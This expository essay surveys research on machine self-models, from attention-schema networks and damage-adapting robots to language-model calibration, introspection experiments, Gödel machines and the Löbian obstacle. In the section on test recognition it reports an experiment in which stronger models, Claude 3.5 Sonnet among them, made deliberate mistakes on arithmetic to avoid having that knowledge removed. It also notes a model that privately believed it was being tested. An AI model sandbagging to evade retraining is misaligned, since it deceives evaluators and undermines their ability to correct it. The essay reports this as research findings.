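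The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, a co-author of the self-prediction study, has proposed that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, which he calls an attention schema. According to the theory, this model helps the brain control its attention and helps people understand each other, since someone who can model their own attention can use the same machinery to model another person's. In a neural network, "attention" is a mechanism that gives some parts of the input more influence than others. It works quite differently from attention in the brain, but a network can still learn to predict it.

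*Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in two cooperative games. In one, agents had to avoid moving ghosts, and in the other, two agents cleaned a maze together. The researchers compared five ways of combining attention with a component that could monitor or control it. In the version closest to Graziano's theory, this component predicted the result of the agent's attention and could switch off parts of that attention.

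That version did best, but Liu and colleagues called the results preliminary and the advantages "marginal". Premakumar and colleagues later cited the same work as showing that an attention schema "greatly improves performance" when agents must cooperate, a stronger claim than the original paper makes. Liu and colleagues also tried a variant that predicted its attention but could not control it. This variant was not among the best performers, so the benefit may depend on using the prediction to control attention.

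Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, separated the ability to understand others from the ability to be understood. They first trained networks to classify pictures of things such as golf balls and garbage trucks, and gave some of the networks an attention schema. They then recorded one network's attention, scrambled half of the recordings, and trained another network to identify the genuine ones.

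When both networks had an attention schema, the judge was right 81 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 71 percent when only the network that produced the recordings had a schema. It was barely better than guessing when only the judge had one (55 percent) or neither did (53 percent). The schema therefore helped mainly by making a network's attention easier for other networks to recognise. It made no significant difference to how well the networks classified pictures or learned a second picture task.

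In another experiment, pairs of networks coloured in an image together. They earned a shared reward for each newly coloured pixel and lost some of it when both chose the same pixel. Neither could see its partner's current choice, so it helped to predict where the other would colour. The average reward was 2.04 for pairs in which both networks had an attention schema, 1.91 for mixed pairs and 1.76 for pairs with no schema. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels, while its partner stayed cautious. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the network with the schema had become easier to predict.

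It is less clear that self-prediction caused this. The attention schema came with a component that switched off some of the network's attention, leaving attention patterns with many zeros. Such patterns may be easier to tell from scrambled ones, even if the network cannot predict them. An experiment that kept the switching but removed the prediction would help separate the two explanations.

### When a self-model pays

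A self-model's clearest gains come when the robot's body changes. An intact robot arm could also plan around obstacles using the manufacturer's model, but that model becomes wrong when a motor fails or the arm bends. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that a self-modifying program can change its own code, whereas a humanoid must also keep its body model up to date.

Soft robots especially need a self-model, because their material wears out quickly and its bending is hard to describe with equations. MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* describes a soft hand with no sensors, whose control system relies on a single camera that records how the hand moves. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, built a soft wrist from plastic lattices, then cut it with scissors, melted parts of it and repaired it with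 glue.

Their method starts with a list of 54 ways to damage one of the lattices. One network compresses any combination of these into three numbers, and another uses the numbers and the lattice's current shape to predict the forces on it. After new damage, neither network needs retraining. The program calculates the forces that several typical kinds of damage would produce and finds the mixture that best fits a few seconds of new measurements. This cut the error in the predicted forces by 90 percent. In the best cases, the wrist could trace an outline by feel as well as before the damage. Adapting this quickly depended on training the networks beforehand with about six hours of recordings of intact and damaged lattices.

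A robot can also adapt without a self-model, by changing how it moves until something works. Avtges and colleagues accept that this can work excellently on a well-defined task. But the wrist could not have estimated the forces acting on it this way, and what a robot learns may not carry over to a different task. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a simple animal with few tasks can manage with a single set of learned behaviours, while a complex animal with many tasks benefits from learning about its body separately.

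Learning a self-model takes time and data, which is worthwhile if the model replaces many slow or dangerous physical trials or if the robot can reuse it for other tasks. An image classifier has no body to damage and no actions to plan, and it can easily train on stored pictures, so it is not surprising that self-prediction did little for its accuracy.

A self-model may be useful when other agents are involved, even if it doesn't improve the agent's own skill. The colouring networks earned more reward together, apparently because at least one of them had become easier to predict. Being predictable helps when partners share a reward, but it could be a weakness against an opponent.

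## Do language models know themselves, and does it make them more capable?

A language model has no body, but it could still use knowledge about itself. It might know what kind of system it is, which questions it tends to get wrong, what it would do in a new situation, or what its network is computing at that moment. Researchers test these abilities separately because a model can have one without the others.

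### Facts about themselves

The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) contains more than 12,000 questions that test how well a model understands itself and its situation. *AIs are becoming more self-aware. Here's why that matters* (Miller and Rajakumar, 2024) gives similar examples. Some require only a fact, such as whether the model ever makes up answers. Others require the model to apply a fact to itself. In one test, the model must reply in one language if it is an AI and in another if it is not. When AIs were supposed to use Dutch, GPT-3.5 replied in English, while OpenAI's later model o1-preview replied in Dutch.

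At the end of 2024, models typically scored around 50 percent on questions with four options, where guessing would score 25 percent. Scores on a shorter version of the test had risen by about 15 percentage points in a year.

Models of late 2026 still lack some basic facts about themselves. In a quick experiment for *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, leaving out the system prompt, the background instructions that normally tell a chatbot its name. The models correctly identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier or version. They also estimated their own ability poorly. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and Haiku 5.5, from a lower tier, predicted similar scores for themselves on the Epoch Capability Index, a general measure of AI ability.

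Recent models tended to underestimate what they could do. They barely revised their estimates even when they could search the web and write code to test themselves. Most revisions happened because a model worked out when its training data ended and reasoned that it must have been released after that date.

Variengien suspects that models get their ideas about themselves more from text about older AI systems than from their own performance. This is plausible because training on millions of hard tasks adjusts the weights so that the model succeeds more often, without necessarily storing any record of how often it succeeded.

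*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a larger study of twelve models from six laboratories, using nine public benchmarks. It compared the models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour, and checked whether an outside view of their behaviour would predict it as well as the self-descriptions did. The study concluded that these self-descriptions are generic. A model can therefore sound self-aware by describing a typical AI assistant, and much of the description will happen to be true.

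### Confidence and accuracy

If a model is well calibrated, 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. Telling its right answers from its wrong ones requires a separate ability, called discrimination. A model that solves 60 percent of tasks and always reports 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which tasks it will fail.

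*Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that every model it tested was overconfident, though most were somewhat better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes similar overconfidence on questions whose answers a chatbot cannot look up, such as who will win the next Academy Awards.

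These results don't contradict Variengien's, because a model can be overconfident in a particular answer and still underestimate its general ability, especially if it mistakes itself for an older model.

Extra training can improve calibration, but it may not teach models to judge their own accuracy in unfamiliar subjects. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. The models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other subject areas it tracked how consistent their answers were.

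The difference matters when a model is consistently wrong. If it would name the same wrong city ten times out of ten, it will be confident in that answer. Tracking consistency is still a kind of self-knowledge, because consistency is a fact about the model. The model has learned to predict how firmly it will give an answer, but it has learned to predict whether the answer is true only for familiar kinds of questions.

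The confidence a model states may also be a poor guide to the confidence it can act on. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) borrowed a method from research on animals, which cannot describe their confidence. The model first answers a set of questions, which shows the researchers which ones it finds difficult. Later, it can either answer a question or delegate it. If the model can use its own confidence, it should delegate more of the hard questions. The paper reports that leading models since early 2024 have done this increasingly well, and that they can also make some use of predictions about what they would answer.

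A follow-up, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that the ability differs between factual and reasoning questions, and between multiple-choice and short answers. Models also differ in how sure they need to be before answering. Two models with equally good information about their own confidence could still get different results if one answers too readily and the other delegates too readily.

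### Predicting their own behaviour

A model may delegate the right questions without examining itself, because some questions, such as one about the mayor of a tiny village, look hard to anyone. To rule out such clues, researchers look for privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. People know when they are hungry without observing themselves, while others have to infer it from their expression, words or a physiological measurement.

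*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for privileged access by comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. For example, a model asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" might answer "Togo". In a separate conversation, the model must predict the second character of its answer without first writing the answer or any reasoning. The correct prediction is "o".

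Models were bad at predicting their own behaviour at first. The researchers then trained them on 30,000 examples of that behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of material from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. They also trained a second model to predict the first, using the same number and mix of examples. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed too, even though this training included no examples of self-prediction.

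Models struggled to predict anything about their own behavior that depended on a long output, such as a story, and they sometimes failed on short outputs too, for example when predicting the third word. Training them to predict their own behavior also did not make them better at related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict itself by partly computing its answer and then reading off the property it was asked about. This would explain why models have trouble with stories, because the model would have to work out most of the story before writing any of it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that such a simulation gives the model privileged access, since it can run its own network and an outsider cannot. But they argue that the model could do this without representing its own states. The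 same dispute arose over the chess program that predicts its own later moves by running itself.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study by Song and colleagues (2025) that tested knowledge of language and found no such advantage. The researchers asked models to judge, for example, whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared these judgements with the probabilities that models assigned to the sentences. A model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models.

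*In-Context Neurofeedback* describes another apparent success that did not hold up. One experiment found that a model could write a sentence and then identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. The model's reports later turned out to depend on the sentence's style rather than the setting, so an outsider could have made the same judgement by reading the sentence.

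Later comparisons have given conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about their own behavior and each other's. Both kinds of training helped, but each model judged claims about itself only as well as the other model did. These models are much smaller than GPT-4o or Llama 70B, so size might explain why they showed no privileged access.

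By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour. It helped more than an explanation from an outside model that had seen only inputs and outputs, even when the outside model was stronger. Some of this advantage may come from a model's access to the reasoning it writes before answering, but Gemma 3 models, which do not write such reasoning, also had an advantage.

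*Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence mixed. Privileged access may be real but narrow, covering little beyond what a model can get by starting to compute a short answer. The result on explanations is harder to account for this way, because explaining a pattern of behaviour takes more than previewing one reply.

### Noticing a planted concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic took a more direct approach in late 2025, by changing a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he describes giving the model a request such as "Tell me about bread", recording its activations just before it replied, and subtracting the average activations for other words. This left a pattern of numbers that represented bread. He then added the pattern to the model's activations at one layer, a stage in its processing, while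 asking whether the model detected an injected thought.

The word "bread" appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model could not find the answer there. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named it. Otherwise, the model could have noticed itself writing about bread and guessed that the concept had been injected.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials with no planted concept. The planted patterns also didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. When the pattern was too weak, the model usually didn't detect it, and when it was too strong, the model became absorbed in the concept or wrote nonsense. In one failed trial, Lindsey planted "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything, then added that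 the ocean remained calm.

Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests a use for this ability. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally answered that it was an accident. But if he had also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activations, the model tended to answer that it had meant to write the word. It seemed to check its activations from before the word appeared, which could help an agent distinguish its own mistakes from tampering.

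Researchers repeated the main experiment on models whose weights anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the ability to detect planted concepts to two groups of signals. One group makes the model answer no unless the other, which responds to a disturbance, suppresses it. This mechanism is absent before post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers suspected that post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts. When they removed a pattern of activations associated with refusing requests, the model detected far more of the planted concepts.

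*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) got a large improvement without changing the network, by giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Even when the model denied noticing anything, its activations showed clear signs of detection, though these faded in the final layers. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a model specifically for the task, and the model's skill carried over to concepts outside the training data.

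| Experiment | Model | Trials with a planted concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% noticed and named | 0 in 100 trials |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% noticed, 4.6% also named | 0% |
| Same study | Gemma 3 27B without the refusal pattern | 63.8% noticed, 24.1% also named | 7.3% |
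| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen 32B, before and after the document | 0.3%, rising to 39.9% noticed | rose by 0.6% |
| *Training Introspective Behavior* | A model trained for the task | 85% accuracy | 0% |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different concepts, methods and standards of success. But the low rates for ordinary models evidently understate what some of them can do.

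It is less clear that the ability is introspection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that models often noticed a change but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". Singh and colleagues added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without altering its activations. Four open-weight models often mistook these prompted concepts for planted ones, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish the two. The models may therefore detect something unusual without detecting its source.

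Singh and colleagues also point out that a simple rule could pass the basic test by reporting tampering whenever the activations exceeded a certain size, much as a smoke alarm responds to smoke without representing a fire. They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so it is unclear whether those models would do better.

Shiller (2026) reran many of these experiments on a wide range of models in *LLM Introspection* and called the results "fairly messy". Other factors, including models' training to deny mental states, could account for much of the apparent introspection. Shiller argues that companies with access to the most promising models now have to show that those models are truly different.

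### What is self-assessment worth?

More capable models often do better on tests of self-knowledge. SAD scores rose as models improved, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in Lindsey's experiments, were the best at noticing planted concepts. Among the other Claude models, though, capability and detection were not strongly related. Even a perfect correlation would not show that self-knowledge makes models more capable, because a larger network or better training could improve both.

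A simple example shows how self-knowledge could help on its own. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of tasks. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and passing earns 0. If it attempts everything, its average score per task is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2.

Now suppose the model correctly recognises 80 percent of the tasks it can solve and 80 percent of those it can't, and attempts only the tasks it thinks it can solve. Its average is

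(0.6 × 0.8 × 1) − (0.4 × 0.2 × 2) = 0.48 − 0.16 = 0.32.

Its problem-solving skill has not changed. It now attempts 56 percent of the tasks and gets about 86 percent of those right. But a comparison with other ways of choosing tasks shows that not all of the gain comes from telling tasks apart.

| What the model attempts | Average points per task |
|---|---|
| Everything | −0.20 |
| A random 56% of tasks | −0.11 |
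| Nothing | 0.00 |
| The tasks it thinks it can solve | 0.32 |
| Exactly the tasks it can solve | 0.60 |

The model could get from −0.20 to 0 with only an accurate estimate of its overall success rate. An attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is more than two thirds, so a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time and can't tell which tasks it is more likely to complete should decline them all. The remaining gain, from 0 to 0.32, requires telling those tasks apart.

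The benefit also depends on the penalty for mistakes. The selective model solves only 48 percent of all tasks because it skips some that it could have solved. On a benchmark that counts right answers and ignores wrong ones, it would score lower than a model that attempts everything. With these success rates, being selective is better than attempting everything only if a wrong answer loses more than 0.375 points. If a wrong answer loses more than 6 points, it is better to skip every task.

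Greater skill can make the same self-assessment less useful. Under the original scoring, a model that solves 95 percent of tasks scores 0.85 by attempting everything, but only 0.74 if it passes on every task it flags as too hard, with the same 80 percent recognition rates. It should attempt the flagged tasks too, because it would solve about 83 percent of them. But a model that estimated its overall success rate at 60 percent would pass on them. If the strongest models underestimate themselves as much as Variengien's experiment suggests, this mistake could waste some of their ability.

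Real experiments also have to separate greater caution from better recognition of which tasks are too hard, because caution alone can raise a score. In *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, most models became only slightly less overconfident after experiencing failure. Several Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 did improve their performance in a scenario where they had to acquire resources, but they did so by taking fewer risks, which resembles moving from attempting everything towards attempting nothing.

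Self-assessment can help a model decide how to approach a task as well as when to decline it. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, describes three systems that use it this way. SMART learns when a model's own knowledge is enough and when to use an outside tool, such as a search engine or calculator. MUSE learns to judge its own competence and uses that judgement to choose a strategy for unfamiliar tasks. MetaCogAgent divides work among specialist agents based on each agent's past record and its assessment of the task at hand.

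A higher score for a system like these would not by itself show that self-knowledge helped, because an agent with a calculator may do better at arithmetic no matter how it decides when to use the calculator. A more informative test compares the system with an agent that has the same tools and uses them equally often, but at random moments. In the worked example, the equivalent comparison is between 0.32 and −0.11.

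The self-assessment does not have to come from introspection, either. In Yang's proposed design, which is not yet a working system, other software keeps the authoritative record of an agent's identity, permissions and past performance. The language model may summarise these records but cannot decide what they contain. A table of past success rates on similar tasks would yield the same 0.32 as an inner sense of confidence if it were right equally often. A scaffold can therefore make up for a model's poor self-knowledge in choosing tasks.

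### Correcting their own mistakes

A model could review its answer and fix the mistakes instead of passing on a task it is unsure about. In 2024, Huang and colleagues reported that models could not reliably do this without outside feedback. Zhang and colleagues write that the models in that study failed to correct errors in their own reasoning and often did worse after revising it.

Revision can lower accuracy even when a model has some ability to spot errors. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of its answers right, and its review fixes 20 percent of the wrong ones but spoils 20 percent of the right ones. It gains 8 percentage points and loses 12, so its accuracy falls to 56 percent. To break even, it must fix wrong answers at 1.5 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. A model that starts at 90 percent must fix them at 9 times that rate, so a more accurate model has to be better at telling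 its right answers from its wrong ones for revision to help.

Huang and colleagues' result is old for this field, but in 2026 Zhang and colleagues still treated it as a limit on current models, along with evidence that models often fail to correct a mistake even when told where it is. The experiments they cite for these failures date from 2023 to 2025, so they do not show how well the best models of late 2026 correct themselves.

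The limit also applies only when there is no outside feedback. A coding agent can run its code and see which tests fail, and a mathematical agent can submit a proof to a program that checks every step. Neither needs to notice its own errors if the tests or the proof checker will reveal them.

### Has capability outrun self-knowledge?

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Less than two weeks later, Variengien reported that leading models could not name their own version, and Shiller reported that the evidence for introspection was still messy.

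The contrast is strong evidence that an AI system can do outstanding intellectual work without being able to describe itself reliably. Self-knowledge may still have played a part in the work, though. Most of the introspection experiments used older or smaller models than those that wrote the proofs. Variengien did test current models, but knowing its version number does little to help a model prove a theorem. Sensing that a line of argument is failing would help much more, and a model might act on that signal without being able to describe it.

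Mathematics may also require less self-knowledge than other work. Both proofs have versions that the program Lean can check, so a mistake can be caught before it becomes a result. An agent giving medical advice or negotiating a contract may have no such check, so recognising its own limits would matter more. It is also hard to say how far one ability is ahead of the other, because there is no common scale for comparing a proof with a 20 percent detection rate.

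Measurement becomes even harder when models recognise that they are being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. The descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so, and other methods supported this finding.

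A model that recognises a test may also change how well it performs. Miller and Rajakumar describe an experiment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Models solved arithmetic problems and could read in a document that scoring above 50 percent would lead developers to remove their arithmetic knowledge. Weaker models performed as usual, but stronger ones did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in its reasoning that it would make deliberate mistakes to stay below the limit.

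In that case, situational awareness made the model score below its real capability. Tests of self-knowledge can also underestimate a model, but for a different reason. In the planted-concept experiments, changing the prompt revealed an ability that the model had denied. Evidence from activations can help with both problems, since a model may detect something internally that doesn't appear in its answer.

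## Must a machine understand itself in order to improve itself?

In 1949 John von Neumann lectured on how a machine could build one more complicated than itself. He used "complication" to mean the difficulty of what a machine can do, not how intricate it looks. Animals and plants descend from much simpler organisms, but there seemed to be good reasons to think a machine could not build a more complicated one. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another needs a complete description of it as well as rules for assembling it.

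Von Neumann concluded that a machine with enough parts can build others that are as complicated as itself, or more so. Below that threshold, a machine can build only simpler ones, so each generation is simpler than the last. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, he was looking for the point beyond which machines could reproduce with no outside control. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but he had no exact way to measure complication.

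### A machine that carries its own description

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and artificial muscles. It has a constructor (A), a copier (B), a controller (C) and a tape. The constructor can read φ(X), a tape that describes a machine X, and build X. The copier duplicates any tape without interpreting it. The controller runs the other two in the right order.

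Now let the tape describe A, B and C themselves. The whole machine is then

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

The controller has the copier duplicate the tape and the constructor build a second A + B + C from the instructions. It then attaches the copy to the new machine and releases it.

The tape in von Neumann's self-reproducing machine doesn't describe itself. If it had to, it would need to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that von Neumann avoided this by having the constructor follow the tape as instructions and the copier duplicate it. He also chose not to make the machine inspect its own body, because probing a working part might set it off and change it, whereas a tape stays still.

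To produce a more complicated machine, add the plan of an extra unit, D, to the tape. A parent made of only A, B and C then produces

(A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D).

The offspring can do whatever D does, which its parent could not. A random change to the description of D would also pass to later generations, but most changes to the descriptions of A, B or C would leave the offspring unable to reproduce. Von Neumann later designed a detailed version on a grid of squares. One machine and its tape would fill about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

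This machine has a complete description of itself but no understanding of it. The tape gives the steps for assembling each unit, but not what the unit is for or which change would improve it. Self-description is therefore a much weaker requirement than self-understanding.

### Programs that use their own code

A computer program can carry its own description in much the same way. This line, in the programming language Python, prints an exact copy of itself:

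```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The text in quotation marks does the job of the tape. The last instruction uses it twice, as a template and as the material that fills the template. The symbol `%r` marks where the quoted text goes, and `%%` becomes a single `%`. A small change gives a program that measures itself:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(len(c %% c))'; print(len(c % c))
```

It prints 51, the number of characters it contains.

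The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can use their own code for any calculation. His second recursion theorem applies to any procedure f that always finishes and turns one program's code into another's. For every such f, some program e behaves exactly like f(e). In the example above, f takes any code and returns a program that prints that code's length.

To prove this, let d(u) be a program that runs u on u's own code and then runs the program that this outputs. Let v be a program that takes u and outputs f(d(u)), and let e be d(v). Running e means running v on its own code, which outputs f(d(v)), and then running that program. Since d(v) is e, that program is f(e).

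Zhang and colleagues use this theorem to construct a program that improves itself. They start with a procedure, f_T, that simulates any program for at most T steps. Kleene's theorem then supplies a program that simulates itself. The simulated copy also starts to simulate itself, but the limit of T steps stops this from going on forever. They then add an evaluator, V, which scores the record of the simulation, and a modifier, M, which edits the code in light of the score. The theorem supplies a program ω that applies all three to its own code and produces a successor:

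ω′ = M(V(f_T(ω))).

The successor runs next and can repeat the process.

Nothing so far guarantees that ω′ is better than ω. Zhang and colleagues proved that a program of this kind can reach any other program through a series of changes, including changes to V and M. But in their proof, the program goes through every possible text in turn and its evaluator accepts everything, so it can reach bad successors as well as good ones.

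V has to distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, but no V can do so in every case, because Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its performance meets a given standard. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by having V check only what happens within T steps, so a change that does harm later could still pass.

### Rewriting only after a proof

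In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a much stricter evaluator. A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms, or starting assumptions, describe its hardware, initial code, environment and goal. The goal is usually to collect as much reward as possible over its remaining life.

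The proof searcher looks for a rewriting program and a proof that

u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t),

where u is the total reward to expect. If it finds them in time, the rewriting program takes over and may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. The machine could even replace its goal, but only after proving that this would serve its present goal.

If the machine does not switch, it continues to search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem uses this to show that, if the axioms are consistent, making a proven change immediately has a higher expected value than waiting for an alternative. The left-hand side likewise includes the effects of all later rewrites that the change makes possible.

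The machine doesn't always have to calculate these values to compare them. For example, it might prove that doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher is worth the negligible time the change takes.

Schmidhuber calls the machine "self-aware" because it can inspect and modify all its own behaviour, and he credits its optimality to this. Unlike von Neumann's machine, which just copies its own code, it can work out the consequences of that code. This makes it the clearest theoretical case for self-understanding as a means of self-improvement. The theorem relies only on axioms, code and proofs, so it is not evidence that subjective experience would help.

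The standard of proof is very demanding. Kurt Gödel, after whom the machine is named, showed that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some real improvements, and with limited time and memory it must ignore many more. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much about an unprovable improvement either. But people often adopt a change because it worked in tests, without proof that it will keep working.

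Finding a proof can also take a very long time. The initial searcher tries many programs that write proofs and gives longer programs a smaller share of its time. With 64 possible instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets a share of 1 in 64²⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁶. If that program needed one second to write the proof, the search could take around 10³⁶ seconds, whereas the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The machine could speed up its searcher, but only after finding a proof that doing so was worthwhile.

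### Trusting a successor

A deeper problem with proof arises when a machine builds a successor that reasons as it does. Suppose a machine acts only after proving the action safe, and its successor follows the same rule with the same axioms. The successor will face situations that its maker can't foresee, so the maker can't check every proof in advance. The maker needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. *Tiling agents*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, likewise describes trust in a successor as a proof that its conclusions will be true.

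Löb's theorem, a result in logic, rules out such a guarantee. Any system of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic and can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" can also prove P. Suppose P is "it is safe to press the red button". A maker that could prove "if my successor proves the button safe, then it is safe" could therefore already prove that the button is safe. A general guarantee would let the maker prove every action safe, however dangerous, so its proofs would be worthless.

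Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). Tiling agents build similar agents in a repeating pattern. A maker can prove the guarantee for a successor with suitably weaker axioms, but then each generation would have weaker axioms than the last. Limits on memory and time do not remove the problem, because a version of Löb's theorem also applies to reasoners with those limits.

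A Gödel machine may face the same obstacle if it has to prove that a new proof searcher will be reliable. Schmidhuber's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only changes for which the machine has found a proof.

Machines that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong and sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time. Zhang and colleagues also give up certainty, and require only approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of steps. Löb's theorem therefore limits what a machine can prove about its successor, but does not prevent the successor from being better or the machine from testing it.

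### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose an introspection threshold as a counterpart to von Neumann's critical size. Here "introspection" means a system's ability to simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults. Their paper contains both theorems and conjectures.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| A program can simulate itself for a limited time, evaluate the result and rewrite itself | Proved, if the evaluator and modifier always finish |
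| A self-contained system that can direct changes to every part of itself must carry a description of itself | Proved in their formal model |
| No evaluator can recognise every improvement | Proved |
| Only a system that starts with this introspective design can keep modifying itself recursively | Conjectured |
| AI systems below the threshold stall or get worse, while those above it keep improving | Conjectured |

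The proof about self-description starts with a system that can rewrite any chosen part of itself and leave the rest unchanged. One possible edit is to change nothing, which requires the system to write out all its own code. But a finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself alongside other material, so the system must hold a separate description, as von Neumann's machine does, and have machinery that expands it into the full code.

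The theorem applies only to a system that receives none of its code from outside and calculates every change itself. An ordinary coding agent fails the first condition if it reads its own program from a disk, because the operating system supplies the code. Zhang and colleagues accept that such an agent needs no internal self-description, but say that it then depends on outside support. This dependence is a reason to deny that the agent is fully autonomous, but not to expect its improvements to stop.

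Even when both conditions hold, the theorem requires only a description, not an understanding of it. A program could replace any character in its code with any other and still have no information about which replacements would help. The conjecture requires a model of the system good enough to predict how it works, makes mistakes and responds to changes. Zhang and colleagues do not know whether improvement would begin suddenly at the threshold or increase gradually as self-models improve.

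They give three reasons to think current language models fall short. The most basic is a lack of access. There is no established evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights, which are far too large to fit in the text a model can process at once. An agent may be able to rewrite its scaffold, but this does not change the model inside it.

A second limitation is that each pass through the network performs a fixed amount of computation. A model can do more by writing out its reasoning and reading it back, but it is then processing its own text rather than simulating its weights. Finally, a model's statements about itself may repeat patterns in its training text. The mixed results of experiments on introspection support this concern.

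Zhang and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that a model could describe its weights only approximately, because they are numbers rather than symbols, and that errors would build up over repeated self-modification. A computer stores every weight as a finite string of bits and can copy the whole file exactly. Errors are a serious problem if the network has to represent its own weights in its activations. But an agent with suitable permissions could copy, edit and test the file using ordinary software, which would give it complete access to its weights without understanding them.

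### Improvement without self-understanding

Evolution is the clearest example of improvement without self-understanding. A cell works much like von Neumann's machine, in that it both follows its genes as instructions and copies them. *From Idea to Reality* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who noted that a more complex organism can evolve through changes to the genetic instructions alone, without a redesign of the basic biochemical machinery. A bacterium can become resistant to a drug without representing the drug, the gene involved or itself.

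Nils Aall Barricelli tried something similar on a computer in Princeton in 1953. He filled a row of squares with whole numbers that copied themselves into other squares under simple rules. Some formed groups whose members could not reproduce without one another. In experiments in 1959 and 1960, when two groups competed for a square, his program used a game called Tac Tix to decide between them. It read part of each group as a strategy for the game and gave the square to the winner.

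In several runs, the share of groups that played with some skill increased, even though none of the groups had a model of the game or of itself. The results varied, and in at least one run a parasite stopped further progress.

Zhang and colleagues treat blind mutation as an exception to their theorem and assign it to von Neumann's degenerative range, but this does not fit his account. He distinguished machines by whether they had enough parts, not by whether they chose their changes, and he described how a random change to the tape could produce a new inheritable ability. Random changes mostly do harm, but selection can preserve the few that help.

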